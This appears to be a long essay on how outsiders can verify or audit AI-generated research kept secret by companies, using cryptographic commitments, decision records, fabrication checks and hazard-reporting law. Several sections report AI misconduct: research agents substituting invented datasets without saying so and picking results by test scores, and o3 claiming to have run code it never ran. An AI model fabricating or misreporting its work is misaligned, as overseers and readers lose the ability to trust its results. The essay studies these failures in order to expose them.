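A company can cheat with cryptographic commitments without breaking the cryptography. Suppose it has six drugs in trials, and each trial will either succeed or fail, which gives 64 possible combinations of outcomes. The company could publish a hash for each combination and later open only the correct one. It would seem to have predicted all six trials, and every cryptographic check would pass.

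To prevent this, someone has to count the sealed predictions. A public register could allow one prediction per trial, set a date for opening it, and treat an unopened prediction as a failure. For work by AI agents, the company could commit to a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it, as Zitnik and her co-authors want AI systems to do. If the company fixed the number of hypotheses in advance, statisticians could correct for the ones that failed even if their details stayed secret.

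A register still wouldn't show what the company did before registering. It might test sixty compounds privately and then register a prediction about K-17 alone. The first K-17 result would stay doubtful, but a fresh trial after registration would be good evidence, because luck in the first trial doesn't carry over to the second. The company could also register rival predictions through subsidiaries, so somebody would have to check who owns each registrant.

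AI companies already publish successes without saying how many problems they tried, though not necessarily to deceive anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by an internal model, each with a Lean certificate. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The omission doesn't make the ten proofs less valid, but readers couldn't tell whether the model usually succeeds or hardly ever does. In October OpenAI gave a total, the 4,000 problems, but outsiders cannot check it.

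### Did anybody measure a mouse?

Hashes, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs all start from data that a person or machine has already supplied, so all three checks can succeed even if that data is invented. Suppose an AI agent invents the mouse scores for K-17. The company hashes the file, and later the hash matches. An enclave runs the agreed program on the scores and correctly reports 40 per cent. A zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the committed model wrote the sentence about treated mice having less scar tissue, even though the model made up that finding.

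Better instruments could narrow this gap. A microscope could sign each image with a built-in key, much as an enclave signs its output, and any later change to the image would invalidate the signature. But the microscope would also sign an image of tissue from the wrong mouse, so someone trustworthy still has to be present when the technician labels the sample.

For a drug, testing by a contract laboratory is slower than the cryptographic methods but more useful, because the laboratory's staff handle the animals themselves. If they also find 40 per cent less scarring, outsiders have good reason to believe that K-17 works in mice, though they still can't be sure that the company ran its own mouse experiment.

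## Could outsiders detect fabricated or borrowed results?

Outsiders who see only a finished paper often miss fabrication. In the most detailed test so far on AI research agents, an AI reviewer did about as well as chance when given only the paper, and much better once it also had the logs and code. Borrowed ideas are harder to trace because the evidence may be in the developer's training data.

### Four problems that can look the same on paper

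Suppose something is wrong with the claim that K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, reduces scarring by 40 per cent. An agent may have made an honest error by misreading a column of the spreadsheet. A scientist at the company may have typed in false mouse scores to please investors. An agent may have written up plausible scores without ordering any experiment, and nobody at the company noticed. Or the experiment may have been real and the number right, but the idea of testing K-17 came from another group's unpublished draft.

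Readers of the paper might not be able to tell whether a false result came from a misread data column, an agent that reported an experiment it never ordered, or a dishonest scientist. The raw data and code would reveal the misread column, and the run record should show whether the agent ordered the experiment. To catch the dishonest scientist, investigators would need the contract laboratory's own records, because an employee can falsify the company's files.

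If the company had borrowed the idea, the mouse data would still be in order, so investigators would need to see the agents' prompts. If the draft had reached the model during training, they would also need to know what data the developer trained the model on. Outsiders can mostly check whether a result is correct without this information, but they need it to trace where the result came from.

### How investigators usually find fabrication

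Some checks need only the published result. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised this test in 2016, tried it on 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible average in about half of them. Most were probably typing or rounding mistakes, so an impossible average is a reason to ask for the data but doesn't prove fraud.

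Investigators can do much more when they have the underlying data. A well-known 2012 paper on honesty relied partly on mileage figures from a car insurer. The data stayed private for eight years, until the paper's authors posted them in 2020. About a year later, the blog Data Colada, working with anonymous researchers, showed that somebody had fabricated the figures. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000.

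Image checkers also work from published evidence. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues checked 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8 per cent.

Failed replications expose fraud slowly, and outsiders can attempt a replication only if they know the result and the method. Around 2001, physicists in several countries tried to repeat Jan Hendrik Schön's experiments at Bell Labs, and many blamed their own technique when they failed. The fraud came to light in 2002, when other scientists noticed identical random noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments. By then Schön had deleted most of the raw data.

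A researcher's colleagues can see how the work is done, which is the nearest human equivalent of an AI system's run record. Three junior colleagues caught the psychologist Diederik Stapel in 2011, after journal reviewers had missed the data he invented for dozens of papers.

AI agents could make several of these methods less effective. People who invent data tend to be careless. They copy an image, or forget that few motorists drive 50,000 miles a year. An agent can invent scores with a realistic spread for a group of mice and generate a new image for each mouse. As invented data become more realistic, investigators will have to rely more on records that the agent didn't write, such as the contract laboratory's invoices.

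### What the logs revealed about two AI scientists

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a study by three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can take a machine-learning project from first idea to written paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They looked for four kinds of flaw.

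The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of twenty, without knowing how hard they were. Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the researchers added the best known score for each dataset. Easy datasets then rose from 18 to 47 per cent of its choices.

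To look for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data, so that an honest method could score only about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system looked at the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample, or with one it had made up. The two systems made such replacements in seven of their 40 runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not mention them, and neither did some of The AI Scientist's.

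A paper that reports a score on one dataset when the agent used another describes a test that never took place, though the study does not call this fabrication. The motive seems to have been convenience. In one case, Agent Laboratory wrote in its log that an invented dataset would make training or prototyping faster, but the paper did not mention the substitution.

The third flaw tested was reporting whichever measure of success looked better. The researchers supplied two equally valid measures and arranged the data so that one would come out lower. They found no sign that either system chose a measure because it gave the better result. The order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory's choice, and The AI Scientist v2 often used other measures instead of the two supplied.

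Both systems did worse on the last test, which checked whether they selected results after the fact. Each had to choose the best of five candidate projects. When the researchers reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores alone, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49 per cent of the time. It had never done so before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A system that chooses projects by their test scores will tend to publish results that look good by chance.

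The researchers then tested whether a reviewer could spot these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted those flaws by hand, altering the code and logs to match. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the reviewer and had it classify each project as containing the flaw or not. Random guessing would be right half the time.

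| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the logs and code, the reviewer caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects, up from 47 per cent. It also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones, so if only one project in twenty were flawed, about seven in eight alarms would be false. A company could fairly object to a public accusation based on such an alarm, but the alarm would be a good reason to have a person read the log.

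The results come from two systems working on machine learning in 2025, with models that are now old, and no human reviewer took part. A specialist might do better than Gemini with the paper alone, and a newer model would probably do better with the logs. The size of the improvement could therefore change, but access to the logs would probably still help, because even an expert can't detect a discarded experiment from a paper that leaves it out.

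The study also assumed that the logs were accurate. A company could edit its logs to hide real flaws, much as the researchers edited logs to make planted flaws visible. Publishing a hash of the run record while the work is under way would make later edits detectable.

### Claims of work that never happened

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running any. When questioned, it sometimes elaborated, in one conversation claiming to have used a laptop.

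OpenAI measured something similar that August by removing the images from questions about scientific charts. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the newer GPT-5. In a sample representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI put the rate of deceptive responses at 4.8 per cent for o3 and 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 when it was reasoning.

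The improvement is large, but even a low rate matters in a long project. If an agent gave a deceptive response 2.1 per cent of the time and each step were independent, about two-thirds of fifty-step projects would contain at least one deceptive response. This is only an illustration, because research steps aren't independent and ordinary chats are a poor guide to laboratory work. Several generations of models have also appeared since.

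### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company said it had to protect its technology from competitors. When The New Yorker asked in 2014 how the machine worked, Holmes replied that "a chemistry is performed", which the magazine called "comically vague".

Patients had been buying Theranos's blood tests since 2013. In February 2015, John Ioannidis complained in a medical journal that the company had published almost nothing other scientists could assess. That July, researchers from Mount Sinai in New York had 60 healthy adults take the same tests from Theranos and two established laboratories. Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. The researchers had no access to the company's method and didn't need it, but they could run the comparison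 only because Theranos was already selling tests to the public. They published the results in 2016, after the scandal had begun.

Former employees, who had access that outsiders lacked, helped the Wall Street Journal reveal in October 2015 that Theranos ran most of its tests on commercial machines from other manufacturers. According to US securities regulators, the company's own device handled only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered. One of the employees, Tyler Shultz, had written to New York State regulators under a false name in 2014. Theranos's lawyers accused him of leaking trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Congress did not add whistleblower protection to trade-secret law until 2016.

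Theranos later voided two years of results from its device, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. The fraud was eventually detected, but secrecy gave the company about two years in which patients relied on the tests. K-17 would be harder to expose because no patient can buy it yet. Only the company behind K-17 and its contract laboratory would have the evidence, perhaps for years.

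### An experiment at an unnamed company

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rogers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams of materials researchers, who then discovered 44 per cent more materials. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers covered it.

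In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT. In May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy law and published no findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what its investigators found.

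Economists often promise anonymity to companies that share data, so the missing name was not suspicious in itself, but it kept readers from asking the company whether the experiment had happened, a question it could have answered in an afternoon. The person who raised the alarm had no special access but knew the field well enough to find the story implausible. Judging results by their plausibility works less well when AI generates them, because many people now expect an astonishing rate of discovery.

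A journal could deal with such cases without much effort. An editor could learn the company's name in confidence and ask the company to confirm that it supplied the data, without publishing the name or seeing any trade secrets.

### The CRISPR-like repeats

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology laboratory and its first discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA, similar to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. The company said Claude had found it autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The search took 950 agents 21 hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) ("AI companies cast AI as the discoverer, out of step with how science works") reported that the enzyme was already known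 and that the repeating pattern around it was new.

Some biologists thought Anthropic had oversold the finding. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a viral post, endorsed by Eli Lilly's chief executive, arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist connected with the University of Copenhagen, objected that the Copenhagen team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also been sharing its research, including unpublished drafts, with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, and stopped using Claude.

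Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

Coincidence is quite plausible. Two groups looking for strange repeats in similar DNA data may well notice the same one, and the Copenhagen group had studied such systems for years. If Anthropic's reply is accurate, it rules out the two most obvious ways the drafts could have reached the agents. But outsiders have to take the reply on trust, because Anthropic holds the relevant records: the agents' prompts, which would show how much direction the scientists gave; the access logs, which would show who had opened the conversations;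 and the training records, which would show whether the drafts were in the data.

Outsiders could take an open-weight model released before Mestre shared the drafts, and give it the same DNA data and a general instruction to look for unusual systems. If the model found the pattern, nobody would need the drafts to explain Anthropic's success. A failure would mean little, since an older model is likely to be weaker.

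### Buckmaster's question about Codex

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, produced by an unreleased internal system, along with a version in Lean.

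Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, on closely related problems. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, heavily and put their unpublished drafts into Codex. Their breakthrough came on August 15. Willison (2026) quotes both sides' accounts of what happened next in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

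OpenAI said that on September 1 it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then set its model to work on all the open problems, and the agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours later. Buckmaster, who spoke to OpenAI before the announcement, asked when the company had sent the first prompt. By his account, OpenAI agreed after some delay that it had done so in the past few days, after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training, and said he got no answer.

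*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company first said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed the pair's private data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result, according to *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (Research POP, 2026), a summary of a report in Science.

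The later reply is much stronger than the first, and it covers the most valuable period if "recent" goes back to the August breakthrough. Whether it covers the rest of the year's work depends on what OpenAI meant by "recent". Neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claims to have proof that a company used their work. The Lean code can't show whether one did, because a stolen proof would pass the same check as an original one.

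A provider could also learn users' ideas without training on their transcripts. Research POP points out that a provider could analyse conversations in bulk to learn which problems were attracting attention or close to a solution, and that a small group working on an unusual problem would stand out. A promise not to train on chats doesn't necessarily forbid this. There is no evidence that it happened in either dispute.

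OpenAI does acknowledge one influence, the rumour. Just hearing that somebody may have solved a famous problem is a reason to spend a great deal of computing time on it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their proof private, but word of a result got out, and that was enough to start a competitor working on the problem.

*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", recounts that Buckmaster traced the solution's basic approach to earlier work by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The essay objects that readers therefore cannot tell which ideas came from the company's staff, which from its agents and which from earlier work.

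### Would a decision record help?

Journals increasingly ask scientists to say whether they used AI. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in PLOS Biology, Trattner (2026) argues that this leaves out which choices the AI shaped, even though AI systems now help decide what to study. He proposes that scientists keep a short record during the work, which would let others check those choices.

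Existing disclosures vary a lot in how informative they are. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed ones in mathematics, and opens with its own. Kretschmer says he used a GPT model to find historical examples and legal precedents, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. That is enough detail for an essay, but a reader would learn almost nothing about K-17 from "we used AI agents to select compounds".

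*Disclosure is not documentation* says a fuller account of AI use would include the task, the model, the prompts or at least their type, what the researchers did with the output, and how a person checked it. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, an analysis of biology preprints, found that disclosing AI use did not reliably indicate that a paper also shared its code or data, even when the authors named the tool and explained its purpose.

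A decision record for K-17 might fit on two pages. It would show that the agents ranked four million molecules and a chemist approved sixty, when the company ordered the mouse experiment and under what order number, and why somebody excluded three mice. A person could read it, which may not be true of the full logs, and competitors would learn much less from it. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* adds that this kind of documentation gives outsiders a starting point if they ever have to investigate.

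A dishonest scientist would lie in the record, as Theranos would have. An agent that keeps the record could invent an entry as easily as an experiment. The order number is therefore the most useful line, because the contract laboratory has its own copy. The company could also have a separate program compile the record from the agent's logs. That might have caught the invented dataset in the Carnegie Mellon study, since the agent had given its reason in the logs.

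In the Anthropic dispute, a record of who chose the data and what the scientists told the agents would help settle whether Claude worked as independently as the company said. In the OpenAI dispute, such a record could have settled Buckmaster's question about the first prompt straight away. It would not have settled his question about training, because his drafts could have entered the training data without a decision by anyone working on Navier–Stokes. That would require a separate record of what went into the model, and someone outside OpenAI to search it.

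Trattner's proposal also depends on journals, which can make demands only of people who want to publish in them. Anthropic and OpenAI announced both results on their own websites. A company that never submits a paper could still keep a decision record and publish its hash at the start of a project, without revealing any secrets unless a dispute arose. It would have some reason to, because a company accused of taking an idea can currently offer little in its defence beyond its own denial.

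## Who would catch a dangerous finding that is kept secret?

Often only the company itself could catch a dangerous finding it keeps secret. No general US law requires a company to show outsiders what its AI agents discover so that they can check it for dangers. Laws that require companies to report particular hazards depend on the company recognising the hazard first.

Secrecy can reduce or increase the danger of a hazardous finding. In the case of K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, keeping every result secret would prevent criminals from learning about a poison among the discarded compounds, but it would also prevent doctors from seeing evidence of heart damage. Publishing every result would give doctors that evidence but also reveal the poison to criminals.

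### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

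The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects, and the government asked its biosecurity advisory board to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

The board read revised versions in March 2012 and changed its mind, by a unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's. One reason was that the government had failed to find a workable way to send the full methods only to scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

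This review happened because the scientists wanted to publish. The board saw the manuscripts only after the experiments were over, and it could only give advice. If a company had paid for the same experiments and sent nothing to a journal, the board would have had no manuscripts to review.

### Biosecurity rules and private money

The US still oversees dangerous biology mainly through federal funding. A 2024 policy would have required institutions with federal life-science funding to review risky work on pathogens and toxins. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means making a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, but this penalty does not deter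 companies that receive none.

The order also told officials to write a strategy for research without federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to carry out that strategy. A strategy doesn't bind private laboratories by itself, so applying binding rules to all privately funded research would probably require an act of Congress.

Some existing rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Anyone in the United States who holds certain listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government, and some experiments on them need advance approval. But these rules mostly regulate physical material. A company whose AI agents design a dangerous virus on a computer may have nothing to register, and a newly discovered poison may not be on any list.

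In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that for a security conference they had taken an AI system that normally steers drug designs away from toxicity and made it do the opposite. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them and did not publish the list. Nobody outside the company had been in a position to point out the potential for misuse, and the researchers admitted that it had never occurred to them before the conference invitation, although they had worked on AI for drug discovery for years.

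### Warning the people who can fix it

Computer security has a well-established compromise between publishing a dangerous finding and keeping it secret, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a software flaw privately tells whoever maintains the software, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing its reports within about a week of making them, naming the affected product but giving no technical details. Outsiders therefore learn that a finding exists, and when to expect the details, before they learn what it is.

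heise's *Google*, a news report from May 2026, describes a similar case. Google learned that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw found with AI, one that let them get past the second step of a login. It told the maker of the affected software and gave the public few details.

A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to handle because no single company can fix it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers about RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Both concern 1,024-bit keys, which are old and short. In one, two AI agents working with human cryptographers repeated a known way of forging a signature without the secret key. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* ("Four billion queries for a single forgery: AI has tested the limits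 of RSA"), one forgery took computing time equal to 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380, mostly because of better code. The other paper proposes a method that, in theory, would cut the computation needed to factor each additional key to about a thirtieth, after a large initial computation.

The only fix is for everyone who still relies on such keys to replace them, so a private warning to one software maker would have achieved little. Publication also carried less risk than it might seem. US standards had long since stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Another group had published the original forgery in September. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, that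 forgery was practical against 1,024-bit keys and also lowered the estimated security of longer ones in some uses.

Full publication worked well in the case of HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering for use against future quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic released a paper on an attack one of its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview, along with code demonstrating it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. Because HAWK was still only a candidate, publishing the attack endangered few people, if any.

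### Two encryption warnings in one week

Anthropic gave outsiders two weeks to study its research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, before publishing it. On November 16, 2026, the company shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which had formed amid that month's rumours about code-breaking.

The main result was an attack that would need a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical. The danger is that somebody will improve the attack. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems, and asked NIST to standardise more alternatives.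 Readers who didn't trust Anthropic's assurance that today's systems were safe had an independent one from CIRG and could look up the papers.

Two days later, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. In its guidance, the NSA listed methods to remove, including some that protect ordinary websites, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

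Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged these weaknesses on December 5. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages had left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged.

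Withholding the methods was probably right, because many computers still depend on the vulnerable systems and replacing them takes years. But a hospital or bank deciding whether to spend heavily on replacing its systems early can rely only on assurances from two companies and the government that it can safely wait. The companies could have asked a few independent cryptographers to assess the severity and publish a one-page verdict without the mathematics. CIRG did this for the lattice papers, though with the mathematics included.

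### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont began using a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon in West Virginia in 1951. By 1961 its researchers knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then looked at seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA and found that two had eye or face defects. Seven births are too few to prove much, but the company's tests also showed that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. By 1984 DuPont had detected PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities.

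The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned this in 2001 from Robert Bilott, the lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying. The farmer had sued DuPont, and Bilott had read the files that a court ordered the company to hand over. In 2004 the agency brought a case over DuPont's failure to report what it knew. In December 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay a fine of $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. It was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, and according to The New York Times Magazine it came to less than 2 per cent of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year.

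A separate settlement with local residents paid for an independent panel of scientists, who drew on health data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. A payment that large is a much stronger deterrent than the fine, but the settlement came 36 years after DuPont tested the babies.

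DuPont's scientists had found the hazard on their own. Outsiders added a reason to act on it, but they could do that only after a lawsuit opened the company's files.

### The duty to report a substantial risk

DuPont had been legally required to speak up. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical. They must tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a "substantial risk of injury to health or the environment", unless they know the agency already has that information. In practice the EPA allows 30 days.

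Under the act, a company also generally cannot claim confidentiality to stop the EPA from disclosing a health and safety study of a chemical on the market. It can still protect information that would reveal how it makes the chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. The disclosure layers allow a similar separation between evidence of harm and manufacturing methods.

Many companies ignored the duty to report. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced and capped fines to companies that searched their files for studies they should have sent, and those companies turned in more than 10,000 studies. This is one of the few large counts of hazard evidence that companies had withheld, and it covers only the companies that came forward.

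A finding reported to a regulator may still not reach the public. The Intercept found in 2021 that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 and had made only one easily available. The agency blamed a lack of resources and resumed publication in 2022.

### Would the duty cover what an AI agent finds?

No US law requires a company to report a hazard simply because its AI agent discovered it. Section 8(e) can apply to such a discovery, regardless of who or what did the analysis, but it leaves large gaps.

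One gap comes from the word "obtain". Under EPA guidance, a company obtains information when an officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance does, and it is also responsible for what a prudent person in its position would know. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so if one records in an unread log that a solvent looks likely to cause cancer, the company could argue that it has not obtained that information. The EPA could answer that a prudent company would read its agents' logs. If the company's argument succeeded, it might own the finding as a trade secret, as John Villasenor argues, before it had any duty to report it.

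The duty also falls only on companies that make, process or distribute the chemical. Suppose an AI developer's agents analyse public health records and find that another firm's solvent is harming factory workers. The developer does none of these things with the solvent, so it could keep the finding for a paying client or delete it. The manufacturer would have to report the finding only if it learned of it.

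The act also doesn't cover drugs. K-17 falls under the drug regulator, which requires a company running human trials to report serious new risks, including ones found in animals. Other laws cover pesticides and consumer products. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires AI developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries. These requirements don't cover a toxic solvent because it isn't that kind of risk.

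Congress could extend the duty to anyone whose AI system produces credible evidence that a product is harming people. "Credible" would be hard to define, because agents that test thousands of hypotheses will produce hundreds of false alarms. The EPA, which took years to post 1,240 reports, could not investigate them all. Requiring a repeat of the analysis on fresh data, and a report only if the result holds up, would remove most of the false alarms.

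### Can trade secrecy double as hazard control?

A company could argue that it protects the public by protecting its secrets, and that outsiders therefore don't need to see them. The argument has five premises:

1. Some AI-generated results would help people do serious harm if they became public.
2. The measures that keep a result from competitors also keep it from criminals and hostile states.
3. The company will maintain those measures because the result is worth money.
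4. The company will notice that the result is dangerous and deal with it sensibly.
5. Nobody else will find the same thing soon.

The December warning and the 2022 experiment both support the first premise. The second is mostly true, although a company that expects rivals to poach its staff may not have prepared for foreign spies. Such a company also shares many secrets with partners. For example, the contract laboratory that tested K-17 has samples of all sixty compounds.

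The third premise holds for K-17 but much less well for the poison. The company guards K-17 because it hopes to sell it. The poison is one line in a table of failures, valuable mainly because it would save a rival some work. If the company went bankrupt, someone might buy the table at auction without knowing what was in it.

Most of the problems are with the fourth premise. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals employed experts on toxicity and still had not thought about misuse. A company whose agents produce more records than its staff can read will miss more. It may also prefer not to look, because under a law like section 8(e) it would have to report a risk it found and may then lose a product. If it never asks its agents to check, it has nothing to report. Agents make checking easy, so a company that doesn't check has a weaker excuse than DuPont would have had in 1981.

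A company that does look for evidence that its product is harmful has an interest in hiding any it finds. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) point out that companies gain at least as much from hiding data that shows wrongdoing as from hiding data that doesn't. Charging a fee for trade-secret protection would therefore not discourage harmful secrets more than harmless ones. Their paradox is that a court or agency often can't tell which secrets deserve protection until somebody has examined them thoroughly, and it may lack the staff to do so. Journalists and researchers would do the work, but showing them the information generally ends the secret. Buccafusco and colleagues see no politically feasible general solution and favour separate limits on secrecy in particular fields. The chemical act's treatment of safety studies is one such limit.

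OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, within months of each other, and they warned in a joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy may therefore only delay discovery by others. That delay can still be very valuable if somebody uses it to protect vulnerable systems. The two companies told the government, and the NSA told network operators to hurry. If the companies had told nobody, an attacker who found the same weaknesses in 2028 would have faced the same vulnerable systems as one who found them in 2026.

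The argument therefore justifies keeping some results from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. A company can't be relied on to spot every hazard, and defenders need the time that secrecy provides.

### What wider review would risk

A company can object that every extra reader is another person who might leak. Suppose fifty employees know about a dangerous result and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 39.5 per cent. Adding three outside reviewers with the same individual chance raises it to 41.3 per cent. This increase is small, though it would be larger if the reviewers kept the file on badly protected laptops. If only two employees knew, adding three reviewers would raise the chance from about 2 to 5 per cent, and the company's objection would be much more serious.

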